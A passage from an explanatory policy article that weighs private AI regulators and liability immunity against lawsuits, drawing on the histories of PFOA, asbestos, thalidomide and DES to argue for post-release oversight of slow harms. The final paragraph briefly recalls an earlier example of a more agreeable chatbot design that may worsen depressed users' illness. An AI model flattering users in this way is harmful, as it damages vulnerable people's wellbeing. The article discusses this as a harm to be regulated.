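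Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that all of a regulator's clients would lose their immunity if the commission revoked its licence. That gives companies a reason to avoid a lax regulator, but it might also make the commission reluctant to revoke a licence, because careful clients would lose their immunity too. Haykel warns that under a California bill with a similar design, the officials in charge might not know enough to notice that a private regulator's methods were out of date.

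Ball's immunity would affect the hospital far more than the student, because the hospital's loss came from misuse, while the student used her chatbot as its maker intended. She could still sue, but she would face the same difficulties she does now.

### How well do regulators handle slow harms?

Regulators know less than AI developers do, and Weil thinks they are good at enforcing established precautions but poor at making companies search for new ones.

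Regulators may also come to serve the industry they oversee. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are somewhat safer from this, because it is harder to influence many judges in many states than one agency. Ball adds that lawyers, doctors and teachers might press an AI regulator to restrict products that compete with them. Even a popular agency may lack resources. Ball gives the example of the federal office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has support from both parties but too little money and outdated computer systems.

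Regulators have been slow to act on some harms that take years to appear. The Environmental Protection Agency set its first enforceable limit on PFOA in drinking water in 2024, 40 years after DuPont found the chemical in its neighbours' tap water and 12 years after the C8 panel finished its work. The agency tried to ban asbestos in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later, and the agency did not ban the last type still in use until 2024. Lawsuits had exposed both dangers years or decades earlier.

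Approval before sale can work well when harm appears quickly. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused birth defects in about 10,000 children elsewhere, and her refusal spared the United States most of that harm. But the FDA had approved DES for pregnant women in 1947. Thalidomide's effects were visible at birth, while the cancers DES caused appeared too late for an ordinary trial before sale to detect. The FDA also failed to act when a 1953 trial found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, and doctors could prescribe it for that purpose for another 18 years.

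Rules for slow AI harms would therefore have to continue after release, with a duty to study long-term users and an agency that could order changes. In the earlier example of the more agreeable chatbot, every depressed user might lose in court because none could show that the design had probably made them ill. But an agency that had seen the company's experiment could order the company to withdraw the design without identifying the users it had harmed.
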